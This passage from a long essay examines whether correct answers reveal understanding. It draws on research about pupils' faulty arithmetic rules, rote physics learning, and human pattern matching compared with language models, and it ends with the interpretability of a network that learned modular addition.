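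The course made it easy to keep using such rules. It grouped exercises by type, sometimes with a model answer first, and Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the model and race through the rest. When Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the key's answers and changed his own to match. He called this hunt for acceptable answers "a wild goose chase". The key listed only one form of each answer, so 2/4 was marked wrong where the key had 1/2. Benny rightly saw that this was unfair. But he concluded that his other rejected answers were also right answers in a different form, so he never learned from the marking that his rules were faulty.

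Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons during eight weeks of twice-weekly visits. Five weeks later Benny could convert 29/10 and 8/100, but he still said that .3 + .4 was .07. He also accepted .7 as the answer to 3/10 + 4/10, and explained that the two problems differed because only one used decimals. He was more bothered by adding heights from a tape measure. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm. He knew the total was 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30, and he wanted to find out why.

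Benny was one of six cases in Erlwanger's dissertation, according to Leatham (2014). Erlwanger doesn't report how many of Benny's right answers on the tests came from faulty rules, and the 80% pass mark allowed him to pass with up to a fifth of his answers wrong. The case proves that a pupil can pass such tests for years with badly mistaken ideas about decimals, but one case can't show how many pupils do.

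### Faulty rules for subtraction

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who were building computer tutors, began looking for the rules behind pupils' wrong answers. They used the programmers' word "bug" for a precise error in a procedure. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists the bugs found in subtraction, including one called Stops-Borrow-At-Zero. A pupil with this bug borrows correctly unless the digit to borrow from is a zero. In that case the pupil adds ten to the current column but takes nothing away from the columns to the left.

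| Sum | What the pupil does | Pupil's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | Subtracts without borrowing | 35 | 35 |
| 83 − 29 | Borrows from the 8 | 54 | 54 |
| 404 − 187 | Adds ten to the units but leaves the 0 alone | 227 | 217 |

In the third sum the pupil gets 14 − 7 = 7 in the units. The 0 in the tens column should have become a 9, but the pupil treats it as an ordinary 0, borrows from the 4 and gets 10 − 8 = 2. The hundreds are then 3 − 1 = 2. This pupil would get full marks on a worksheet with no zeros in the top row, even if every sum needed borrowing.

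In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) argue that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. One boy's teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. For 2975 + 1828, he wrote 1 for 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 17 and 3 for 2 + 1, and got 3191. The sum came from a word problem, and since the teacher saw only the final answer, she also concluded that he had trouble with word problems.

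VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, reports 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. VanLehn argues that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from worked examples, whatever the teacher says while working them. Some pupils, for instance, answer 75 − 25 with 410. They borrow in the units column, write 10 there and write 4 in the tens column. They seem to have learned to borrow unless the top digit is larger, but the correct rule is to borrow only if it is smaller. The two rules differ only when the digits are equal, so a child could see many examples without seeing one that shows which rule is right.

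Not every error fits this picture. VanLehn found that bugs appear and disappear, sometimes within one test. He suggests that pupils who get stuck improvise a way past the difficulty and may improvise differently next time. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, note that diagnostic programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. The model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* did somewhat better, accounting for about two thirds of the errors ten-year-olds made on over 1,500 problems, excluding slips with number facts.

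Clear cases also make up a fairly small share of answers. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* used data from about 300 pupils and found clear systematic mistakes in 13% of the answers. When SPC, a regional organisation of Pacific countries, set Year 4 pupils a hard subtraction in 2021, 22.3% got it right and 7.7% took the smaller digit from the bigger one. But the 13% and 7.7% count only wrong answers, and faulty rules also produce right ones, which nobody looking for errors would notice.

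### Sheep, goats and buses

Another shortcut, used on word problems, is to pick out the numbers and combine them with whichever operation seems to fit. A team at a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble tested for this with questions that have no answer. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) reports that the team told 97 pupils aged about seven to nine that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils calculated an age from the numbers.

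The team then gave several such problems to more classes and asked the children what they thought of them. In the same age group, 127 of 171 pupils took the problems seriously. Only 23 of 118 older pupils did, although about a third of the older pupils gave an age. Some pupils voiced doubts as they answered. One wrote that the captain was 26 and the problem was fine, but couldn't see what sheep had to do with a captain.

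The children did check whether the answer was a reasonable age, or whether the story made sense, but not whether the numbers had anything to do with the question. One older pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected 130 and 120 as too old and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. In a class of 28, nine children refused to work out a captain's age from sheep but said that a teacher whose classroom had seven rows of four tables was 28.

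Pupils have shown the same habit on a problem that does have an answer. In the early 1980s the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils know, asked thirteen-year-olds how many buses an army would need for 1,128 soldiers if each bus held 36. The division gives 31 with 12 left over, so the army needs 32 buses. About 70% of the pupils divided correctly, but only 23% answered 32. Another 29% wrote "31 remainder 12", and 18% wrote 31. About two thirds of the pupils who divided correctly could not, or did not, use the result, yet an item that asked only for 1,128 ÷ 36 would have given them full marks.

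The French researcher Guy Brousseau used the term "didactic contract" for the unspoken expectations between teachers and pupils. Pupils expect, for example, that a problem set in class has an answer and that the numbers in it are the ones to use. A child who gives the captain's age may be following these expectations rather than failing to think. The Grenoble team asked one child to work out his or her own age from a number of pencils, and the child said 20. When told that this was obviously wrong, the child blamed the questioner for not giving the right numbers.

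In *How Old Is the Shepherd*, Kaplinsky likewise describes pupils who knew the question was crazy but felt obliged to answer it. One of them got 120, said there wasn't enough information, seemed uncomfortable with that and guessed 90. The best evidence comes from changing the setting. In 1997 Thomas DeFranco and Frances Curcio gave twenty American sixth-graders a written bus problem, and two answered sensibly. When the same children had to order minivans by phone for a class party, sixteen ordered a sensible number.

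So most of those twenty children could interpret a remainder, and the written test understated what they knew. The classroom-rules explanation reflects well on the pupils, but we still can't infer understanding from their right answers. If children expect to solve every problem by calculating with the numbers in it, they can get most ordinary word problems right by the same habit that leads them to calculate a captain's age.

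### Physics students who could do the calculations

Some university students also give right answers by rote, though they have passed many more exams than Benny had. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about thirty questions on forces and motion that needs no calculation. Its wrong options are things that students really believe. In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students must say which exerts the greater force on the other. By Newton's third law the forces are equal, but many students who can recite the law choose the truck.

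Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, read Hestenes's earlier work and was sure his own students would find such questions too easy. When he gave them to his class around 1990, one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things". The class did much worse than he had expected.

Mazur then put two problems about electric circuits in the same exam. One was a standard calculation of currents and voltages in a circuit with several resistors. The other asked how closing a switch would affect the brightness of some bulbs and other quantities. A physicist would find the second easier. About half of the students (52%) did roughly equally well on both, but 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs and only 9% did substantially worse on the calculation. The students who did worse on the bulbs had learned a recipe for writing down the equations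 of a circuit, which doesn't require any idea of what the current is doing.

More practice may not fix this. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students how many physics problems they had solved. Their answers ranged from 300 to 2,900 and averaged about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known misconceptions about mechanics, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better. The counts are the students' own estimates, and since the lowest was 300, the study can't show whether the first few hundred problems help.

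*Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* compares the two abilities. Weak students on a mechanics course watched a worked solution to a hard problem about rotation, then tried a problem with the same structure and a question about the ideas behind it. Their success on the problem did not correlate with their understanding of the ideas. The study covered only students who were already doing badly, and one would expect them to copy a method minutes after seeing it demonstrated.

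The American physicist Richard Feynman told a similar story about teaching in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s. His students could state precisely how reflection polarises light, but when he asked them for an example, they didn't realise that the sunlight reflected off the bay outside the window was one. He concluded that they had memorised everything without knowing what any of it referred to. This famous account is testimony, not a test result. Feynman, who enjoyed a good story, told it from memory decades later and gave no scores.

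### Asking people whether they understand

People are often poor judges of whether they understand something, so a tester who distrusts their right answers can't rely on asking them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Their ratings fell again when they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

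Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it in other groups too. General overconfidence doesn't fully explain it, because people lowered their ratings much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. They seem to know whether they can do something, but not whether they could explain how something works. One likely reason is that a zip is easy to use and its parts are visible, so people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

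The experiment measured confidence rather than test performance, and adults who can't explain how a flush toilet works have never taken an exam on it. But it helps explain why Benny and the physics students didn't complain that they were lost. They could do the exercises, and they had no occasion to find out what they couldn't do.

### How common it is

None of these studies estimates what share of all right answers people give by rote. The nearest figures come from two particular tasks. About two thirds of the thirteen-year-olds who divided correctly didn't turn the result into a number of buses, and 39% of Mazur's students did much better on the problem they could solve by recipe than on the one that tested the idea. People who suspected a gap between right answers and understanding chose these questions to reveal it, so a random sample of exam questions would probably show a smaller gap.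 Some of the 39% may also have partly understood circuits, since a lower score on the second problem doesn't mean they understood nothing.

Even so, the figures are too high for testers to treat such cases as rare exceptions. The exams were ordinary ones that schools and a leading university had used in good faith for years, and they did not exclude such cases. The idea of a keystone set depends on good exams doing so, and perhaps the best ones do.

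Pupils are capable of more than rote learning. Skemp describes a neighbour's seven-year-old, a very bright boy who regularly cried over his mathematics homework. Skemp thought the boy wanted reasons and that his lessons offered only rules. When Skemp used plastic cubes to teach him the reasons, the boy learned quickly and enjoyed it.

### Teaching the reasons

If right answers and understanding were unrelated, it would make no difference to transfer whether teachers explained the reasons. In 1999 Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Martha Alibali tested this with fourth- and fifth-graders and problems such as

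3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

Children often write 15 because they take the equals sign as an instruction to add everything up. Some pupils had a short lesson on what the equals sign means, with no method for solving the problems. Others learned a correct method. Both groups improved, but most of the pupils who learned the meaning worked out a correct method themselves and could adapt it to new kinds of problem. Those who learned the method used it well on familiar problems but had limited success applying it to new ones.

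The largest comparison comes from physics. In 1998 Richard Hake collected results for 6,542 students on 62 introductory courses, most of whom had taken the Force Concept Inventory at the start and end. To compare classes that began at different levels, he calculated how much of the possible improvement each class had made:

g = (average % after − average % before) / (100 − average % before)

A class that rises from 40% to 70% gains 30 of the 60 percentage points available, so its g is 0.5. The 14 courses taught by traditional lectures had an average g of 0.23. The other 48, in which students regularly had to predict, discuss and defend their answers in class, averaged 0.48.

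Teachers chose their own methods and sent Hake their own results, so keener teachers may account for some of the difference. The inventory is also a fixed set of questions, and a teacher who knows it can coach students to pass. Mazur's later results make coaching a less likely explanation. When he replaced much of his lecturing with short questions that students argued over in pairs, g rose from 0.25 to 0.49 in a year. His students also did better on a test that included calculations, although he spent less class time working through problems. But a g of 0.48 still means that the average class got about half as many questions wrong at the end of the course as at the beginning.

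## The argument that ordinary human understanding is rote

If good students often give right answers by rote, it may seem unfair to fault a machine for doing the same. In February 2019 a machine learning researcher told the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model, was just a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. In a post that the SSC Podcast (2019) carried, Alexander says he wanted to reply that the researcher's mother was one too, but held back even though he thought it was true.

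The retort depends on two premises:

1. Anything that answers by applying learned patterns does not understand what it is saying.
2. People mostly answer by applying learned patterns.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to conclude that people mostly don't understand what they are saying. Anyone who finds that absurd but accepts premise 2 has to give up premise 1 and conclude that applying patterns is compatible with understanding. Only the second conclusion helps the case that machines understand, because the first leaves the critic's objection to them in place.

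Alexander's post then compares three plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria being the powerhouse of the cell, a more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and the third rewrites the whole sentence. Pupils who explain the idea in their own words, which teachers usually count as a sign of understanding, seem to be further along the same scale. It is hard to say where on the scale copying stops, but that doesn't show that a pupil who can explain mitochondria is only a very careful plagiarist.

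### Babbling and skimming

The economist Robin Hanson comes close to the first conclusion in *Better Babblers* (2017), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. The lowest order of this knowledge is which words are common, the next is which word tends to follow another, and higher orders cover longer stretches of text. After eighteen years as a professor, Hanson believes that the median student mostly learns "low order correlations", such as which words belong together and which combinations sound good, even when the teacher tries to convey a deep structure of concepts. He says most students get an exam question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one these correlations suggest.

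Economics has many questions of this kind. Suppose frost destroys half the coffee crop, and an exam asks what happens to the demand for coffee. Students have often read that people buy less when prices rise, so they may answer that demand falls. But demand in the economist's sense hasn't changed, because people would still buy as much as before at any given price. They buy less only because the smaller supply has raised the price.

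Hanson calls talk that relies on low-order correlations "babbling". He finds it in polite conversation about the weather, in inspirational talks, and in public intellectuals discussing quantum mechanics or consciousness without understanding them. This is one teacher's impression, with no scores to support it, although the physics students who could calculate currents but not predict which bulb would brighten fit the description well. He also says that low-order correlations are far from enough for human-level proficiency in many fields. He claims that a great deal of talk involves little understanding, not that everyone lacks understanding or that babblers know no subject well.

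In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) extended the idea to readers. Sample texts written by GPT-2 seemed normal when she skimmed them and absurd when she concentrated. In one, scientists name some unicorns after their single distinctive horn, but the animals have four horns in the next sentence. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing odd in the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot".

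Constantin's other evidence comes from interviewing job applicants. They all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had not seemed any brighter. When readers commented that they could usually tell how clever someone was from a chat, she accepted that she had probably overgeneralised from her own experience. She suspected that they asked more probing questions than she did.

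Someone who misses a contradiction while skimming wasn't following the text, which is different from not understanding their own words. People who skim a report on unicorns don't usually claim to have understood it. She found the errors she lists by rereading the same texts more carefully, so her own case shows that the same person can skim without following a text and also read it with understanding.

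### Chess, improvisation and blind rules

Research on experts supports the second conclusion. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each of several positions from real games, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon inferred that masters do better on real positions because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, not because they have better memories in general. A master has probably stored tens of thousands of these groups.

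Premise 1 would then imply that chess masters don't understand chess, at least when they play from these patterns, and hardly anyone believes that. The groups the master remembered often contained pieces attacking or defending one another, so they carried information about the game. Unlike Jones, who relayed moves between two grandmasters, a master can also find a good move in a position that nobody has played before.

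The experiment tested memory for positions, however, and choosing a move may take more than recognising a position. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in games at normal speed. If grandmasters chose moves by recognition alone, the extra time should have made little difference. Patterns probably suggest which moves are worth considering, and players then reject some of the bad ones through slower calculation.

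In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden store of settled beliefs and reasons behind what they say. In his view, they make up an answer on the spot, guided by how they dealt with similar cases before, and mistake it for a report of what they thought all along. He draws on experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, who asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained their supposed choice by citing features of the face they had rejected.

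Chater's view partly supports premise 2, because he thinks people work from precedents instead of principles. But he also thinks they make up new answers, which is almost the opposite of reciting old ones, and he thinks highly of the imagination this takes. His evidence is strongest against people's explanations of their own choices, and someone who invents a reason for preferring one face to another may still understand arithmetic.

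Wittgenstein writes in the *Philosophical Investigations* that when he obeys a rule he does not choose, and that he obeys it "blindly". His point is about how far people can justify what they do when they follow a rule, though the remark is sometimes taken to mean that all rule-following is mindless. Someone adding 68 and 57 can justify writing 5 in the units column by saying that 8 and 7 make 15. Asked why this justifies it, the person might cite a rule for applying the rule, and then a rule for applying that one. If every step needed another rule, nobody could add, so at some stage people must simply go on as they have learned to.

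That makes the last step blind in everyone, including the best mathematician, but some people can give more reasons than others before they reach it. Skemp's pupil, who misplaced the decimal point in divisions, ran out of reasons immediately. Someone who knew why the point moves could have given several, and would have avoided the mistake. Wittgenstein also thought that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, so he didn't regard acting without further reasons as a failure to understand. If his remark supports either side, it counts against premise 1.

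### Two defences of the second conclusion

Dada states the second conclusion openly in *The Chinese Room Fallacy and Eliminative Materialism*. He describes understanding as "hierarchical memorization", in which people memorise simple things first and then build more abstract ones from them. People say that a three-year-old who counts to ten understands how to do it, even though the child knows no number theory. An expert psychologist uses statistical formulas without deriving them, and facts about the brain without knowing the physics behind them. If understanding required a grasp of every layer down to the foundations, no one would understand anything.

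But few critics of machines ask for that much. Skemp's pupil didn't know the reason for one rule of arithmetic, and learning it would not have required any physics. Dada's full definition also goes well beyond memorising, since it includes applying memorised material to new contexts and building on it, which is roughly what transfer tests try to detect. A critic could accept the definition and still ask whether a particular machine or pupil meets it.

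*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) bases a related defence on the work of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a language is everything its speakers say and write, and that the main influence on it is how often they use its elements. In classical Latin, for example, the word for eighteen meant "two from twenty". Speakers replaced it by analogy with the more regular numerals, which is why Italian has *diciotto*, "ten and eight". If people form words and sentences by analogy with ones they have heard, then applying learned patterns is part of knowing a language, and critics can't cite a model's use of such patterns as proof that it lacks that knowledge.

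Borchmann distinguishes this from repeating word sequences. A program that only counts which words follow which cannot detect that "Anna likes cats" resembles "Lily loves dogs", because the sentences share no words. Newer models can treat the two as similar because they represent words by their relations to other words. But he considers it irrelevant whether a model's grasp of these relations amounts to human-like understanding. He argues that patterns are compatible with linguistic competence, and does not argue for the stronger claim about understanding.

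### The same questions for people and models

Psychologists have known for decades that people's reasoning depends on the subject as well as on the logic. In a task devised by Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its back. The right choice is A and 2, since only an A paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of this task, and none solved it. About three quarters of them solved a version with the same logic in which they had to check that beer drinkers were old enough to drink.

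Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, test premise 2 by giving people and language models the same questions. They also mention a simpler case from Lupyan's earlier work, in which people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes call 798 odd, and many who correctly call it even still say it is "less even" than 400.

In the new study, 142 people and 46 models read short descriptions of everyday events, each with a blank and two possible answers. Each person answered 55 of the 433 questions. People chose the answer scored as correct 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

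Four of the questions were about soup.

| Description | Answer scored as correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets warmer. | stove | 100% |
| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |

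On average, only about eighteen people saw each question, so the individual percentages are rough, but the gap between 31% and 95% is much too large to be chance. Other small changes had similar effects. Everyone said that a wagon moves if Ali pushes it from behind, but only a quarter said that it stays still if he is sitting in it. In a later set of questions that differed only in the food or drink on the table, 79% of people expected coffee to get colder, but fewer than 1% expected stew to.

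To find out whether people were just careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another group of 70. (The paper's methods section gives 49 people for this test, and 25 models instead of 46.) They repeated questions that people had got wrong and asked them to justify their second answers. A wrong first answer raised the odds of a wrong second answer by a factor of about 3.8, and people often defended their mistakes. If the researchers repeated only those questions, it isn't clear what they compared the answers with. Still, random slips would be unlikely to produce such persistent errors.

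The models tended to find the same kinds of question hard as people did. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that scored only 61%. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. On the later questions, where only one object changed, the correlation was 0.40. The most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made.

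The researchers then looked for the source of this likeness inside the models. They examined attention heads, components that help a model relate the words in a text to one another. They made two kinds of variant of each question. One changed something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a vase, and the other changed something that should, such as replacing "north" with "south". They copied a head's activity from a variant into the model while it processed the original question, and measured how far the answer shifted. From this they could tell whether the head responded more to the specific content or to the abstract relation.

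When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the heads most sensitive to content, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. This pattern held on average across the 15 models they examined this way. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models answer in human-like ways because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. They find it dubious to conclude that people don't really reason, so their view is closer to the second conclusion than the first.

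### Whether the people were wrong

Some of the answers counted as errors are quite sensible. Hot soup on a table gets colder, but soup just out of the fridge gets warmer, and people couldn't answer that it stays the same. Readers also expect the details in a story to matter. If someone mentions soup and then a stove, readers naturally suppose that Ali means to heat the soup, much as the French pupils supposed that the sheep and goats had something to do with the captain's age. This may also explain the answers about the coffee and the stew, since a coffee on the table is usually a hot drink someone has already made, whereas a stew and a stove in the same story suggest cooking.

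In other places the answer key looks mistaken. In one question, Milwaukee is south of Mark, Mark goes west, and the reader has to say where he is in relation to the city. The options are northeast and southeast, and the key gives northeast, but someone who starts north of a city and goes west ends up northwest of it. In another, a painting on Ali's left moves left, and the key says it is now on his right, so the 70% of people who answered "left" were marked wrong. A third asks where a wine glass was standing if Ali bumped it and the wine spilled on the floor. The key gives "floor", but 73% of people chose "table", where most wine glasses stand.

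Many of the errors are nevertheless real. An empty glass that falls over doesn't make the table wet, but 38% of people said it would. Turning round doesn't change Milwaukee's compass direction, yet only a third of people answered that the city was still to the east. The paper's main example contrasts supposedly easy compass questions about distant places, such as Chicago, with questions about nearby objects, such as paintings. People did better with the distant places, but only by 64% to 58%.

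The faulty items make the 71% figure hard to interpret. They matter less to the similarity between people's and models' answers, because the two can match whether or not the answer key is right. But the faulty items do weaken the claim that such agreement reveals a shared failure to reason.

### Shared errors and shared methods

Shared errors don't prove a shared method, just as right answers don't prove understanding, because different processes can produce the same answers. Language models are especially likely to match people's answers for different reasons, because they learn from what people write. A model can pick up a common human mistake from text without having whatever causes it in people.

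Studdiford and Lupyan recognise that behaviour alone does not show which method produced it, so they also examined the attention heads. They could do this only for the models, so their conclusion about human reasoning still depends on the similarity between the models' answers and people's. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like people's, but it also lowered accuracy more than the other changes did, on average across the 15 models. Those heads tend to be in the earlier layers, where damage can disrupt every later layer. Some of the similarity may therefore have been lost because the models were working less well overall.

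The soup questions provide some evidence that the methods differ. Like most people, an earlier Google model, gemma-3-27b, wrongly answered that soup on the table would get warmer. When the description ended with the soup getting colder and the blank was its location, 95% of people answered "table", but the model preferred "stove". People evidently knew that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, even if they hadn't used that knowledge in the first question, while the model's answers showed no sign of this knowledge in either question.

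### What counts as a pattern

A deeper problem is that "pattern" can cover almost anything a person might learn. A memorised phrase is a pattern, but so is Newton's law of gravitation, which someone learns once and then applies to apples, moons and tides. If the law counts, premise 2 is true of everybody, including physicists, and premise 1 implies that Newton did not understand gravity. If only memorised phrases and surface cues count, premise 1 is fairly plausible, but premise 2 is false of anyone who can work out an answer they have never heard. The argument seems strong only if "pattern" has the narrow meaning in premise 1 and the wide meaning in premise 2.

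Hanson's terms have the same flexibility. He describes expert knowledge as consisting partly of "very high order correlations", so the expert and the babbler both know correlations. But the order makes an enormous difference to how someone could know them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible sequences of n words is

10,000ⁿ = 10⁴ⁿ

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ pairs, and a computer can easily store how often each one occurs. But no list could cover the 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten words. A learner who handles long sequences well must therefore have something more compact than a list, just as someone who can add twenty ten-digit numbers must have something other than Levesque's Book A. Calling what the learner has learned a correlation does not show that it is rote.

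Studdiford and Lupyan avoid the worst of this ambiguity by defining what they are looking for. On their account, a pattern matcher responds to the whole situation, including its details, so a change that ought to be irrelevant can alter its answer. Something with a structured model of the world would give the same answer for a jar as for a teapot. This is a good argument against critics who cite the effect of irrelevant changes as evidence that machines don't understand, since such changes clearly affect people too. It doesn't work against critics who object that machines go wrong more often than people do, or in cases where people wouldn't.

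### Whether the speaker could do better

Premise 1 also relies on an inference from how someone produced one answer to whether they understand it. Most adults know from memory that 7 × 8 is 56. Many of them could also draw seven rows of eight dots, count them, and explain why eight rows of seven give the same number. These people understand the answer even though they recalled it by rote. On an ability-based account, understanding is a competence, and a person can have it without using it on an occasion when they answer by rote.

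This is why it matters that inattentive people can stop and check. Studdiford and Lupyan say their participants can step back and see that turning round doesn't move a painting from north to south. Constantin noticed the four-horned unicorns once she concentrated. So people can do a great deal of their talking on autopilot and still understand most of what they say.

Checking does not always correct a mistake. In the repeat test, many people had a second chance and defended the wrong answer. Constantin also taught schoolteachers who generally could not add fractions, and interviewed applicants with advanced degrees in biology who mostly couldn't work out which of two probabilities was larger. Concentrating harder would not have helped them without more knowledge. The first conclusion is right about such people, but only for the subject in question.

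The ability to check no longer separates people from machines either. In 2019 Constantin thought that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not explicit, effortful reasoning. That was a fair description of GPT-2. But DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate system in the comparison with people, is a reasoning model, and it tended to write more before answering the questions that people found hardest. A critic who says that people understand because they can stop and think needs another reason to deny understanding to a model that does the same and gets more of the answers right.

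### Whether people are lookup tables

The most extreme form of premise 2 is that people work like the machine that searches a stored list of conversations. In 1981, Block considered whether he would still call the machine unintelligent if human beings, himself included, turned out to process information in exactly the same way. He wasn't sure. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent.

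But Block denied that this was a concession. Asking what would follow if people turned out to be such machines is like asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist has to agree that God would then exist, but can remain an atheist. Block can likewise accept the conditional and reject the supposition that people are such machines.

Asked how he could be so sure that ordinary human understanding isn't rote, he replied that the suggestion was hard to take seriously. If it were true, a reader who thought of an objection to his paper would be retrieving it from a record of both his argument and the reply, which somebody had made long before and put into the reader's brain. He also said that the evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against it. The size of the table settles the matter more simply, because the table would be too large to fit in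 the universe, let alone in a brain.

Block had no doubt that human thought is much more mechanical than some people like to believe. He expected many people in a long Turing test to reply by free association, without really grasping what the other person meant. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might therefore manage with a fairly small store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. Hanson made a similar point about "babblers" 36 years later. Block used the point only to argue that some version of his machine might be physically possible. But if most people's conversation is easy to imitate, an hour of ordinary conversation is a poor test of intelligence for people as well as machines.

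### One standard for people and machines

Only the argument's demand for consistency holds up. Alexander makes the argument in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a 2025 satire on Astral Codex Ten in which God shows off his human beings and Iblis, the devil, is unimpressed. Iblis has found a man who can solve the problems he learned at school but not a new one that needs the same mathematics. Another falls for a riddle about a pound of bricks, and a woman with a doctorate can't draw a map of Europe from memory. God replies that people have a small working memory, that the question was badly worded, and that they do better when they can write things down.

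Both sides of this quarrel are familiar from arguments about AI, and most readers will think God's excuses reasonable. Anyone who accepts them for people should accept them for a model when there is evidence that they apply, as there was for the model that lost its notes after every move of a game. Likewise, anyone who takes a single silly mistake as proof that a model understands nothing should be ready to say the same about the students who avoided a harmless hole in the trap-table. The demand to judge both by the same standard is most useful when it prompts researchers to collect human scores, which were missing from several of the studies that concluded models fell short.

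A child and a model can be held to the same standard for understanding and still need different evidence to show that they meet it. The same answer can therefore justify different verdicts. Teachers know a good deal about how children misunderstand fractions, so they may learn more from a child's right answer to a well-chosen question than from a model's. Similarly, doctors worry about a temperature in a newborn that would hardly matter in an adult.

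It also counts against defending machines only by pointing out that people make the same mistake. Most people and gemma-3-27b expected the soup on the table to get warmer, so that question alone gave no reason to judge either better at reasoning about soup. Their answers differed when the researchers asked where soup that got colder must have been.

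## Looking at how the answers are produced

Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads because matching answers can come from different methods. Testers can rarely examine a person's thinking this way, but a neural network is a long list of numbers. Anyone who has the list can read all of it, change some entries and run the network again. Working out what the numbers do is harder, and a field called mechanistic interpretability tries to do this. One of its most complete successes is a tiny network from the early 2020s that learned a kind of addition.

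### A network that stopped memorising

Modular addition is addition on a loop, as on a clock face, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. If the loop has 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, then 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions that ask for the sum of two numbers on this loop.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks could memorise part of a table like this and, long afterwards, begin to answer the rest correctly. To find out what changes inside a network when this happens, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one on 30% of the 12,769 questions. They kept the others for testing. The network soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training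 questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%.

The answers alone show that the network had stopped relying on memory, but not what it was doing instead. The researchers found that it treats each number as an angle. In the simplest version, each step round the loop is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is 175.2 degrees and 71 is 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4 degrees, which is 41.4 degrees past a full turn. That is the angle for 13, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

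To turn the angle back into a number, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to be added and w is the size of a step. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But with steps of 3.19 degrees, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could lead the network to choose it. The network therefore adds up the scores from five larger step sizes, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 3.19 degrees. If all five count equally, the right answer, 13, scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

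Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. They split the network's internal activity into regular waves and found that it used only a few frequencies. Most of its neurons, 433 out of 512, closely followed a wave of a single frequency. They also found the formula for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

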